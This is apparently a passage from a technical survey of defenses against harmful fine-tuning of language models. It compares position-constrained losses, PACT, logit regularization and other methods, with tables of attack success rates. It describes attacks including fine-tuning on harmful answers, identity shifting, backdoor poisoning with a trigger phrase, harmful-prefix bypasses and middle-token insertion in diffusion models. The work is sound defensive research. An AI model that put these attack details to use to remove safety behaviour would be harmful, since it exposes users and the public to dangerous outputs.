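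The gradient shows the effect most directly. With $\Delta_t=-\log\rho_t$, the gradient of the loss at position $t$ is

$$-2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The standard fine-tuning loss has the same gradient without the factor in front, $w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)=2/(1+\rho_t^{\beta_t})$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\rho_t=1$, $w_t=1$, and the first update matches that of the standard loss. This is why the loss contains the factor $2/\beta_t$. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, and rises toward 2 as it becomes less likely.

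Suppose the aligned model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" with a probability of 0.001, and fine-tuning on harmful answers has raised this to 0.1. The ratio is 100, and the effect depends strongly on $\beta_t$:

| Constraint strength | Gradient weight left at a ratio of 100 | Ratio at which the weight falls to one half | Training needed to reach a ratio of 100, relative to the standard loss |
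|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | about 59,000 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 9 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 1.7 | about 540 times |

The last column assumes very small, plain gradient steps that act on this one token. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so the delay in a real run will differ. At a strength of 0.1 the constraint is almost absent, because even if "Sure" became certain, the ratio would be 1,000 and the weight would still be 0.67.

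Qi and colleagues work out both extremes. When $\beta_t$ is close to zero, the loss at that position is approximately

$$\frac{2\log 2}{\beta_t}+\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Only the last term depends on the weights, and it is the standard loss. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t,0)$. This is zero when the model gives the token at least the probability the aligned model gave it, which is true before training begins.

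Even a large $\beta_t$ hardly affects tokens that were already likely under the aligned model. If the aligned model gave a token a probability of 0.9, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and the weight at $\beta_t=2$ stays at about 0.9 or higher. The constraint mainly affects tokens that were unlikely under the aligned model, including the very unlikely tokens that open a harmful answer.

Because the weight is always positive, training keeps making a given training token more likely, only more slowly. The loss never pushes the model back toward the aligned model on that token. An ordinary KL penalty would, and it would push harder as the models moved apart. Qi and colleagues prove that in the limit of large $\beta_t$ the loss is lowest only when the two models agree, but the proof requires training data in which every possible next token occurs at that point. A dataset with one answer per request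 doesn't meet this condition.

A tight constraint on the first tokens leaves a gap because all positions in an answer share the same model weights. Training on the later part of a harmful answer, where the constraint is weak, can also make a harmful opening more likely. The loss at the first token doesn't counteract this change, since it falls whenever the token in the data becomes more probable. How well the constraint works therefore has to be tested experimentally.

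Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning. They start with an objective that penalizes KL divergence from the aligned model, with a separate weight $\beta_t$ at each position. Then they assume that each token in the customer's data is probably better than what the aligned model would have written, and model this preference with a sigmoid, as DPO does. The result contains the log-ratio plus a KL term. Because the KL term can't be negative, dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log-probability of that preference, which training with the loss pushes up. In a fine-tuning attack the assumption is false, because the data are worse than what the aligned model would write, so any protection has to come from the limit on how much the model can change.

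The method adds little computing time. The only extra data it needs is the aligned model's probability for each training token, which is computed in a single pass over the data before training starts. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a set of dialogue summaries took 910 seconds with the method and 865 without it.

### What happened on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 for the rest. The first token may need more freedom than the next four because customers' data often begin differently from a chat model's usual replies.

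They tried three attacks. The first trained the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers for 25 epochs (passes through the data). The second, identity shifting, used 100 examples to teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent that begins every answer by agreeing. The third, backdoor poisoning, paired 100 harmful requests with refusals and another 100, each containing a secret trigger phrase, with harmful answers, so that the model looks safe until someone uses the phrase.

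The team also fine-tuned on three harmless datasets: Samsum (dialogue summaries), SQL Create Context (turning questions into database queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They then gave each model the HEx-PHI requests as ordinary prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Before fine-tuning, no attack success rate was above 1.8%.

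| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, standard loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
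| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

These figures are averages over three runs, and Qi and colleagues had already published them in 2024. The constraint stopped most of the damage from all three attacks. Gemma hardly lost any safety on the harmless datasets even with the standard loss, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent there.

The constraint preserved most of the benefit of harmless fine-tuning. Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.5% before fine-tuning to 41.7% with the standard loss and 37.4% with the constraint, so the constraint reduced the improvement by about a quarter. Gemma reached 63.3% with the standard loss and 63.6% with the constraint. On the summaries and database queries, where the score measures word overlap with a reference answer, the constrained versions of both models scored within two points of the standard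 ones.

### Does it matter where the constraint is?

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with the same $\beta$ at every position to test whether the early tokens need a tighter constraint than later ones.

| Result for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Strong on first five tokens | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful examples | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
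| ASR, identity shifting | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| ASR, backdoor with trigger | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Samsum score | 50.1% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 42.5% |
| SQL Create Context score | 98.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 92.6% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

The best evidence for the method comes from comparing the main design with a run that set the constraint strength to 0.1 at every token. In that run, fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusals almost as thoroughly as it did with the standard loss. The two differ only in the strength at the first five tokens, so the tighter constraint there accounts for the drop from 86.2% to 4.6%.

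A strength of 2 everywhere was even safer but cut the mathematics score to 2.1%. That is far below the 25.5% the model scored before any fine-tuning, so the constraint did more than prevent the model from learning. Perhaps the model picked up part of the dataset's answer format without the reasoning, though the experiment can't confirm this. The model still improved on the other two datasets, from 25.5% to 42.5% for summaries and from 14.9% to 92.6% for database queries.

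Using 0.5 everywhere comes closer to the main design. It stopped most of the harmful-example attack but lowered GSM8K accuracy by another 2.6 points. Both designs use the same strength at the first token, so the gain from varying the strength came from tightening the constraint on tokens two to five and loosening it on the rest. The gain was largest for the backdoor, where the ASR fell from 24.3% to 10.9%. About half of the main design's drop in GSM8K accuracy seems to come from the weak constraint, since using 0.1 everywhere already lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 39.4%.

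The experiments don't include the reverse arrangement, with a weak constraint on the first five tokens and a strong one afterwards. That would be the most direct test of whether position matters, because it would show how much a strong constraint protects when it covers only the later tokens.

### The first few updates

The weight is 1 at the start, so the constraint can't restrain the first update, and a few large updates can do a lot of damage. In the harmful-example attack with the standard loss, four updates removed most refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warmup, raising the learning rate gradually to its full value over the first ten updates. If the rate rises in equal steps, the first four updates together are about as large as one full-sized update.

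Their main comparison gave the warmup to the constrained runs but not to the standard ones. A further experiment separates the two:

| ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Standard loss | Standard loss with warmup | Constraint alone | Constraint with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
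| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the warmup helps but most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. They are right about the attacks, since warmup alone did nothing against harmful examples and little against the backdoor, though the constraint needed warmup to work well against identity shifting.

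For harmless data, the constraint contributed less than this conclusion suggests. On Samsum, the constraint alone did not change the ASR, while warmup alone lowered it to 3.8%. On SQL Create Context, either one was enough. A company worried only about customers with harmless data could have got nearly all of the protection in these tests from warmup alone, without changing the loss function and with almost no effect on GSM8K accuracy (41.6% with warmup, 41.7% without).

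The gradients suggest why. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Samsum and SQL Create Context, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, as in a harmful attack. Safety training had led the model to assign very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when a request was harmless. The answers in these datasets start directly with a summary or a query, so the model gave their first tokens very low probability, and fine-tuning made large updates there.

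Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates also disturb the model's refusals, which depend on the same positions. The timing fits this explanation, since nearly all of the loss of safety happened in the first ten updates, the only period that a ten-update warmup affects. By then the ASR had reached 13.6% on SQL Create Context and 22.1% on Samsum, compared with 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600 updates. The team offers this as a hypothesis because the experiment doesn't track refusals from one update to the next.

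### Tests on other models

Two groups have since used the constrained loss as a baseline for their own methods. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests and answers for 20 epochs. They also repeated the identity-shifting and backdoor attacks. Each cell below contains the ASR with the standard loss, then with the constraint.

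| Model | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 97.3% / 5.3% | 18.0% / 12.0% | 10.0% / 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% / 4.3% | 19.7% / 2.7% | 91.7% / 21.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.3% / 6.7% | 4.3% / 1.0% | 94.7% / 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9% / 13.7% | 22.8% / 20.2% | 93.3% / 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.9% / 14.0% | 20.7% / 16.5% | 90.3% / 44.3% |

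The constraint preserved most refusals when five models were fine-tuned on harmful examples. Without it, the same fine-tuning destroyed the refusals of all five. The constraint also worked on other sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, for example, the average share of harmful answers was 11% with the constraint and 85% without it.

The constraint was less effective against the other attacks. The backdoor still worked on more than 40% of requests in three of the models, compared with 10.9% for Llama-2. The constraint made little difference to identity shifting on the two Qwen models, though this attack was also much weaker on them than on Llama-2.

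Goel and colleagues also varied the learning rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. Protection deteriorated sharply at the higher rates, as one would expect from a constraint that begins to act only after the model has changed. It mattered much less whether they updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. The ASR differed by at most 2.4 points between the two methods.

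In one comparison, a KL penalty applied equally at every position did about as well as the position-weighted constraint. With 90% of the weight on the penalty and 10% on the standard loss, harmful fine-tuning produced an ASR of 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 14.0% and 6.7% under the position-weighted constraint. The comparison covers only safety, and a penalty that heavy might well interfere with learning a new task, as a constraint strength of 2 at every position did for Llama-2.

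On GSM8K the constraint had a different effect than on Llama-2. All five models scored higher with the constraint than without it, by 1.4 to 6.2 points. Four of them were already so good at these problems that fine-tuning on them made them worse. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.2% to 74.1% with the standard loss but only to 79.3% with the constraint. When fine-tuning would make a model worse at a task, keeping it close to its starting point can help its accuracy as well as its safety.

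Safety results after this harmless fine-tuning varied by model. The ASR fell from 12.3% to 3.7% on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 14.3% to 12.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose from 14.0% to 20.0% on Qwen2.5-3B.

One set of results from Goel and colleagues needs caution. They mixed 1% to 9% harmful data into ordinary instructions and found an ASR of 3% to 12% with the constraint, against 63% to 95% without it. But for three of the models, the ASR with the constraint is exactly 4.00 points higher than with the team's own method in 14 of 15 settings. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap.

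*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker protection. After fine-tuning on harmful examples with the constraint, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 25.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10.1% for Gemma-3-4B-IT and 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 88% to 95% for the standard loss. For models trained and tested on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests and answers, the constraint reduced the ASR only from about 63% to between 38% and 48%.

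The Llama-2 result is the puzzling one, because Qi and colleagues had reported 4.6% for the same model and An and colleagues followed their setup for the harmful data. A missing warmup could explain the gap. Without a warmup, Qi and colleagues found 29.1% after harmful examples and 23.1% after Samsum, close to the 25.2% and 20.0% that An and colleagues found. Other differences between the setups could also explain it, but anyone who reuses this loss should probably treat the warmup as part of the method.

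Both groups had some reason to want the baseline to do worse than their own methods, so their findings in its favour are more convincing than their findings against it. Together, the tests support a substantial reduction in harm from plain harmful examples on every model tried, though the size of the reduction depends on the model and the training settings. All of these models are small, and nobody has published a comparable test on a large commercial model.

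An and colleagues also object that someone has to set the strengths by hand and that the scheme relies on harmful text appearing at the start of a training answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* chooses tokens by their identity rather than by fixed positions.

### Why this preserves refusal without deepening it

The constraint makes a token hard to learn if the reference model gives it low probability, regardless of whether the response is harmful. An aligned reference model gives "Sure" low probability as the opening after a harmful request, so the constraint protects the refusal.

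After a harmful prefix, the same reference works against refusal. Suppose an aligned model that has begun its answer with "Sure, here is" turns to a refusal at the next token only 1% of the time. If a developer tried to teach a copy of it to refuse 90% of the time at that point, the ratio of the copy's refusal probability to the original's would have to reach 90. At that ratio, with the strength of 2 that Qi and colleagues use for tokens two to five, the gradient weight would be about 0.0002, so the constraint would obstruct recovery just where the harmful answer begins. From the sixth token on, where the strength is 0.1, the same ratio would give a weight of 0.78. Recovery would remain easy to learn there, but only if the training data contained examples of it, which a customer's data normally don't.

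A constrained model might even be easier to attack with a harmful prefix than the aligned model was. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can still teach it to write the later parts of those answers, where the constraint is weak. An attacker who supplies the first five tokens skips the only positions with a strong constraint. The tests after fine-tuning used requests without a prefix, so they can't show whether this happens.

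If a developer used this loss for the original safety training, with a base model as the reference, the early constraint would hold back refusals instead of protecting them. Suppose the base model rarely opens its answer to a harmful request with "I apologize". Raising the probability of that opening from 0.001 to 0.1 gives a ratio of 100, so the weights are the same as in the "Sure" example, 0.18 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.0002 at a strength of 2.

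The reference model in Goel and colleagues' work is the chat model as it was before the attack, which already refuses harmful requests. They compute its predictions by switching off the LoRA weights in the model they are fine-tuning. At one point, however, they describe it as "the base or instruction tuned model prior to alignment", which can be confusing. In work on LoRA, "base model" often means whatever model the added weights attach to, so it is worth checking which model a paper uses before concluding that its constraint helps or hinders refusal.

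A developer who wants refusals that are both deep and durable therefore has to train recovery first, so that the model later used as the reference already refuses after a harmful prefix. Even then, a constraint with these strengths would firmly protect only the recoveries that begin within the first five tokens.

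## Should constraints follow position or token identity?

In a direct comparison, a method that constrained refusal words throughout the answer protected refusals better than a constraint on the first five tokens, but most of its advantage came from changing the reference model's input. Neither approach trains a model to refuse requests that its reference model would not refuse. Constraints on fixed positions are also poorly suited to models that reason before answering or don't generate text from left to right.

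### Finding fifty refusal tokens

The method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, called PACT, chooses its tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model first answers a set of harmful questions. The team then runs both models over those answers and records, at every position, how much more probable each token in the vocabulary is under the aligned model. The average difference is the token's score:

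$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The fifty tokens with the highest scores become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The separate lists for two Llama models and a Gemma model all contain "I", "request" and "fulfill". The score favours common tokens, which helps explain why a comma ranks third. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 0.2, while a hundredfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as only 0.0099.

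To test whether these tokens matter, the team changed their logits while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. Adding 5 to each of the fifty logits, which multiplies a token's odds by about 148, cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same to fifty random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Pushing the model toward the selected tokens prevents harmful answers, although some of the output may be nonsense that a judge counts as safe.

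The paper also concludes that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, but the evidence for that is weaker. Blocking all fifty tokens raised the ASR by only 8 points, to 41.5%. This test seems to have used the base version of the model, which had fewer refusals that blocking could remove.

### How the weighted penalty works

During fine-tuning, PACT compares the model with the aligned reference on the fifty tokens only. At each position it multiplies the reference probability of each token by the token's score, then rescales the results to add up to one:

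$$q_t(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(u\mid x,y_{<t})\,d(u)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of safety tokens. Let $p_t$ be the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same tokens, without the weights. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{T}\sum_t\sum_{v\in S}q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

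The main experiments use $\lambda_{\text{KL}}=3$. The penalty puts no direct limit on the rest of the vocabulary.

Because only the reference side has weights, the penalty both keeps the model close to the aligned model and pulls it toward the most characteristic refusal words. Suppose the set contains only "I" and "but", the aligned model finds them equally likely, and "I" has four times the score of "but". The target is then 80% "I" and 20% "but", so even an exact copy of the aligned model incurs a penalty of 0.19. This pull might explain why some models were safer after training than before.

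If $p_t$ is also rescaled to add up to one, the penalty depends only on the proportions among the fifty tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore cut all their probabilities to a hundredth of their original values without changing the penalty. In practice, though, their logits at the first four answer positions fell much less with the penalty than without it.

The problem is harder when the customer's data are harmful, because a shallowly aligned reference model gives little refusal signal partway through a harmful answer. PACT therefore runs the aligned model a second time on the answer so far, without the request, and mixes the two sets of logits. The team expects the second run to give a clearer refusal signal because the harmful request no longer influences it.

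The mixing coefficient is $c_t=\sigma(I_{\text{ft}}-I_{\text{post}})$. Each $I$ is the share of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the set's total probability, computed for the fine-tuned model and for the reference without the request. A large $I$ means the model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which the team treats as a sign of an uncertain refusal. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73, and the reference without the request has substantial influence even on harmless examples. PACT keeps the coefficient at full strength for the first part of the answer and then fades it out, so the method also depends on token position.

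### Results with different shares of harmful data

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, a news topic classification task, after replacing part of the data with harmful examples. Each cell gives the ASR on HarmBench, then accuracy on AG News. Before fine-tuning, these were 7.0% and 83.2%.

| Harmful share of data | Standard loss | First-five-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
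| 0% | 8.0% / 90.9% | 7.5% / 90.2% | 6.0% / 88.6% |
| 5% | 93.0% / 91.2% | 42.0% / 90.0% | 9.0% / 89.6% |
| 10% | 95.0% / 89.9% | 45.5% / 89.3% | 13.5% / 89.1% |
| 20% | not reported | not reported | 10.5% / 89.3% |
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 11.0% / 89.1% |

PACT kept most refusals at every share of harmful examples, and its accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than with the standard loss. The extra harmful examples in the last two rows came from a different dataset, so those rows differ from the others in more than the share of harmful examples.

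The gap was wider on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. With the position constraint, Qwen reached 56.0% accuracy, slightly below its starting point, and had a HarmBench ASR of 80.0%. With PACT, its accuracy was 80.9% and its ASR was 29.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 78.5% with the position constraint and 0.0% with PACT, although the position constraint gave slightly better accuracy.

These baseline results look unusually poor. Goel and colleagues got far better protection on HarmBench from the same constraint, using a group of models that included these two models. The two teams used different training data and settings, but the PACT team may have tuned its version badly.

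Constraining tokens by identity has a clearer theoretical advantage when harm starts late in a training answer. The team put "I'm sorry, I can't help you" in front of adversarial harmful examples and mixed them into Llama's training data. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 95.0% with standard fine-tuning and 5.5% with PACT. A constraint on the first five tokens should do little against such data, because those tokens already look like a refusal, but the team did not test this.

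### How much does the choice of tokens contribute?

The team also added the parts of PACT one at a time, using AG News with 10% harmful data. The last row below shows the position constraint on the same task.

| Constraint | StrongREJECT ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| Only the fifty safety tokens | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
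| Adding weights | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| Adding the reference without the request | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Fading that reference at later positions | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| First-five-token constraint | 16.9% | 20.0% | 45.5% |

Restricting the penalty to fifty tokens barely changed the HarmBench result. Even with the weights, choosing tokens by identity did slightly worse than the position constraint on all three tests. PACT outperformed the position constraint only after the team changed the reference. They did not try that reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary or on the first five tokens, so the results don't show whether the improvement depends on a token list.

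Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, give another reason to doubt that the exact tokens matter much. Their method, safety token regularization, takes common words from a model's refusals: "I", "cannot" and "can't". It adds a penalty for any change in the logits of the chosen words, at every position in the training answer:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_t\sum_k\big(\ell^{\text{aligned}}_{t,k}-\ell_{t,k}\big)^2$$

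Here $\ell_{t,k}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$. (The paper calls the aligned model the "base model".)

Constraining one word was often enough to keep the rate of harmful answers near or below its level before fine-tuning. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, 62.3% of its answers were harmful with ordinary LoRA and 0% with a penalty on only "I". A Llama-3 model gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 47.3% after ordinary training. The rate after training was 13.5% with a penalty on "I", 7.7% with a penalty on "cannot" and 4.0% with both.

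On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the penalty raised the loss on held-out data only slightly, from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81, while reducing the ASR from 16.7% to between 0.6% and 3.1%. Training steps took about a third longer. On common-sense questions, the penalty raised average accuracy from 50.8% to 67.5% in one setting, but ordinary LoRA had become unstable there. In a more stable setting with fewer trainable weights, the difference was one percentage point.

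Keeping a token's logit fixed doesn't keep its probability fixed. If "I" has a logit of 10 and its only rival, "Sure", has a logit of 5, the model picks "I" 99% of the time. Raising the logit of "Sure" to 12 cuts that to 12%, but the penalty on "I" stays at zero because its own logit hasn't changed.

Bach and Tran found that constraining randomly chosen tokens also improved safety. They suggest that preserving any token-level information from the original model may help, but say the mechanism remains uncertain. One possible explanation is that the model computes all its logits from the same internal state, so constraining a few of them limits how much that state can change.

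This is consistent with the PACT result, where boosting random tokens did nothing. Holding a random token's logit steady may stop fine-tuning from disturbing the model's refusals, even though making that token more likely doesn't cause a refusal. Token identity may therefore matter more for producing refusals than for preserving them.

### Choosing tokens with a steered model

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses token selection to make an aligned model refuse more harmful requests. It extracts a "refusal direction" by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction at one layer, for every token, produces a teacher model that refuses nearly everything. For example, the teacher based on Llama-3.2-3B refused to say who Larry Page is.

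To choose tokens, the team gives the teacher 160 harmless instructions and samples eight refusals to each. At every position they compute

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{original}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

for each token. The 200 tokens with the highest values receive one vote each, and the fifty with the most votes overall become the safety tokens. A logarithm of a ratio rewards rare words that become much more likely, where PACT's difference rewards common ones. Voting keeps a single extreme value from deciding the list.

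The model being trained then writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. At each position, training reduces

$$\sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

without rescaling either set of probabilities. As written, each term is smallest when the model gives a token about 37% of the teacher's probability, so the loss asks for more refusal without demanding a full copy of the teacher. When the team did rescale the probabilities, the average ASR of Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but its average capability score dropped from 69.2 to 66.1.

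SafeSteer worked best on the Qwen models. It lowered the average ASR from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B. Restricting the loss to safety tokens helped preserve other skills. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score for mathematics and coding was 44.9 with the restriction and 41.1 without it.

Choosing the tokens badly weakened refusal. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers used for selection, line breaks and other formatting tokens dominated the list. Training with that list raised ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%, because the model learned to insert empty paragraphs instead of refusing.

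Li and colleagues attribute the failure to shallow alignment, arguing that the unsteered model can't sustain a refusal beyond its first few tokens. But the selection prompts are harmless, so the unsteered model would normally answer them, and its answers would contain no refusal to measure. A fairer test would collect the unsteered model's answers to harmful requests. Still, the failure shows that a selection rule can pick entirely the wrong tokens if it compares the models on the wrong text.

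The list also depends on the length of the sampled refusals. With one token, it consists of openings such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven, words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" rank highest. Li and colleagues describe this as a step toward deep alignment because the longer list captures reasons for refusing. But seven tokens is still very early in an answer, and a richer vocabulary doesn't show whether the model would refuse after a harmful prefix.

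### Weights that need no token list

A list of English refusal words is of little use when a model answers in Bengali. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) teach a model to refuse in languages where its safeguards are weak by training it to imitate its own behaviour in English, without using a word list. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives the request in both English and the other language, plus an instruction to reason in English. The student receives only the request in the other language.

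Their dual-perspective safety weighting decides how much each position counts in the loss. Let $y_t^*$ be the teacher's most likely next token, and let $H_{32}$ be the entropy of its 32 most likely tokens after rescaling, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The weight is

$$w_t=\Big(1-\frac{H_{32}}{\log 32}\Big)\big(1-\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t^*\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The team then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer. A position counts most when the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability. Suppose the teacher divides its probability equally between two tokens, so the first factor is 0.8. The weight before rescaling is then 0.76 if the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.05, and 0.04 if the student gives it 0.95.

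The formula doesn't refer to safety, so a confident disagreement about punctuation would count as much as one about a safety-critical token. To check whether the weighting still favours safety-critical tokens, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark them in each answer. Before rescaling, these tokens had an average weight of 0.189 on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 0.112 for other tokens, so the weighting favoured them by less than a factor of two.

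The weighting's effect on behaviour was also modest. On harmful requests in ten languages, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 21.2% before training. Training it to imitate the English-language teacher without token weights lowered this to 3.3%, and adding the weights lowered it to 2.0%. As with PACT, the source of the refusal signal mattered far more than the choice of tokens.

### Models that reason before they answer

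A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of deliberation before its answer. A constraint on the first five tokens then applies to the deliberation, unless the developer counts from the start of the answer.

The start of a reasoning model's deliberation may be a poor place for a constraint. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced how these models rank possible opening tokens across layers. In the later layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose toward the top while "Sorry" and "I" fell, whether or not the model went on to refuse. If the opening word is the same either way, keeping its probability fixed does little to protect the refusal.

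Even so, the decision may already exist at that point without showing in the output. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the model's internal state at the first thinking token already encodes a refusal decision that closely matches the final response. Its experiments cover open models of moderate size. Together, the two results suggest that an early constraint might still work on reasoning models if it acted on internal states instead of word probabilities.

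*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to read the refusal signal inside several partly aligned reasoning models. The signal held up during the early reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. A constraint on the first few tokens would miss this drop, while one tied to the boundary between reasoning and answer would at least cover the tokens where it occurs, however long the reasoning ran.

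Preserving the probabilities of a fixed list of tokens doesn't necessarily preserve the decision to refuse, because words such as "cannot" and "harmful" can also appear in a deliberation that ends in compliance. In *ShallowDefend*, divergence from the unaligned version peaks around the decision, which suggests a third option of constraining the model wherever it decides.

### Models that don't have to write from left to right

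A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. In principle, it can write the middle before the beginning. Xie, Song and Luo (2026) argue in *Where to Start Alignment?* that the middle of the answer in these models therefore matters more for safety than the opening.

In one experiment, phrases were inserted into LLaDA-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 harmful requests. When the phrase was an agreement such as "Sure, here is" at the first token, the model often began to comply but quickly returned to a refusal. Phrases such as "The next step is" were inserted at tokens 40, 80, 120 and 160. The attack worked better the later the phrase appeared, because the model abandoned even a safe opening to fit the text ahead. The comparison between the beginning and the middle doesn't isolate the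 effect of position, since the phrases also differed.

Attackers who can write only the prompt have trouble exploiting this. An automated search for adversarial prompts made the model write the chosen phrase at the first token in 33% of cases, but at the thirtieth in only 2%. This seems to be because LLaDA fills in its answers roughly from left to right, even though it doesn't have to. Someone who runs the model directly can put text anywhere in the answer, as the researchers did, so this protects only models behind a restricted service.

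Middle-Token Safety Alignment (MOSA) trains the model to place a refusal between tokens 20 and 60. It finds the position in that window where the model assigns the highest probability to a stock refusal sentence. The reward is the log-probability there minus the same quantity for a harmful sentence. A KL penalty of strength 0.05 keeps the model close to the original. Each refusal ends with a token that stops the answer, so a harmful opening can't continue for long.

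Xie and colleagues compared MOSA with early alignment, an otherwise identical method that rewards refusals at the start. By their own judge, the average attack success rate across eight attacks on AdvBench requests was 73% for the original model, 30% with early alignment and 7% with MOSA. MOSA lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.5 points and the coding score by 2.4.

This is good evidence that the best position depends on the kind of model, though it comes from training and testing a single model. Some of the benefit may come from cutting answers short. Xie and colleagues report that under attack the model sometimes began without refusing, refused partway through and then continued incoherently. MOSA still uses a fixed window, so a dangerous answer shorter than twenty tokens could end before the window begins.

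### Does the rule inherit the model's shallowness?

A rule derived from a shallowly aligned model can inherit its shallowness through the tokens it selects and the probabilities it tries to preserve. The choice of tokens is probably the smaller problem. PACT scores tokens along the aligned model's own refusals, where the difference from the base model is usually largest at the start, so opening words such as "I" and "cannot" dominate the list. But a model that switches to refusing in the middle of a harmful answer can use the same words, which work as well at token 50 as at token 1.

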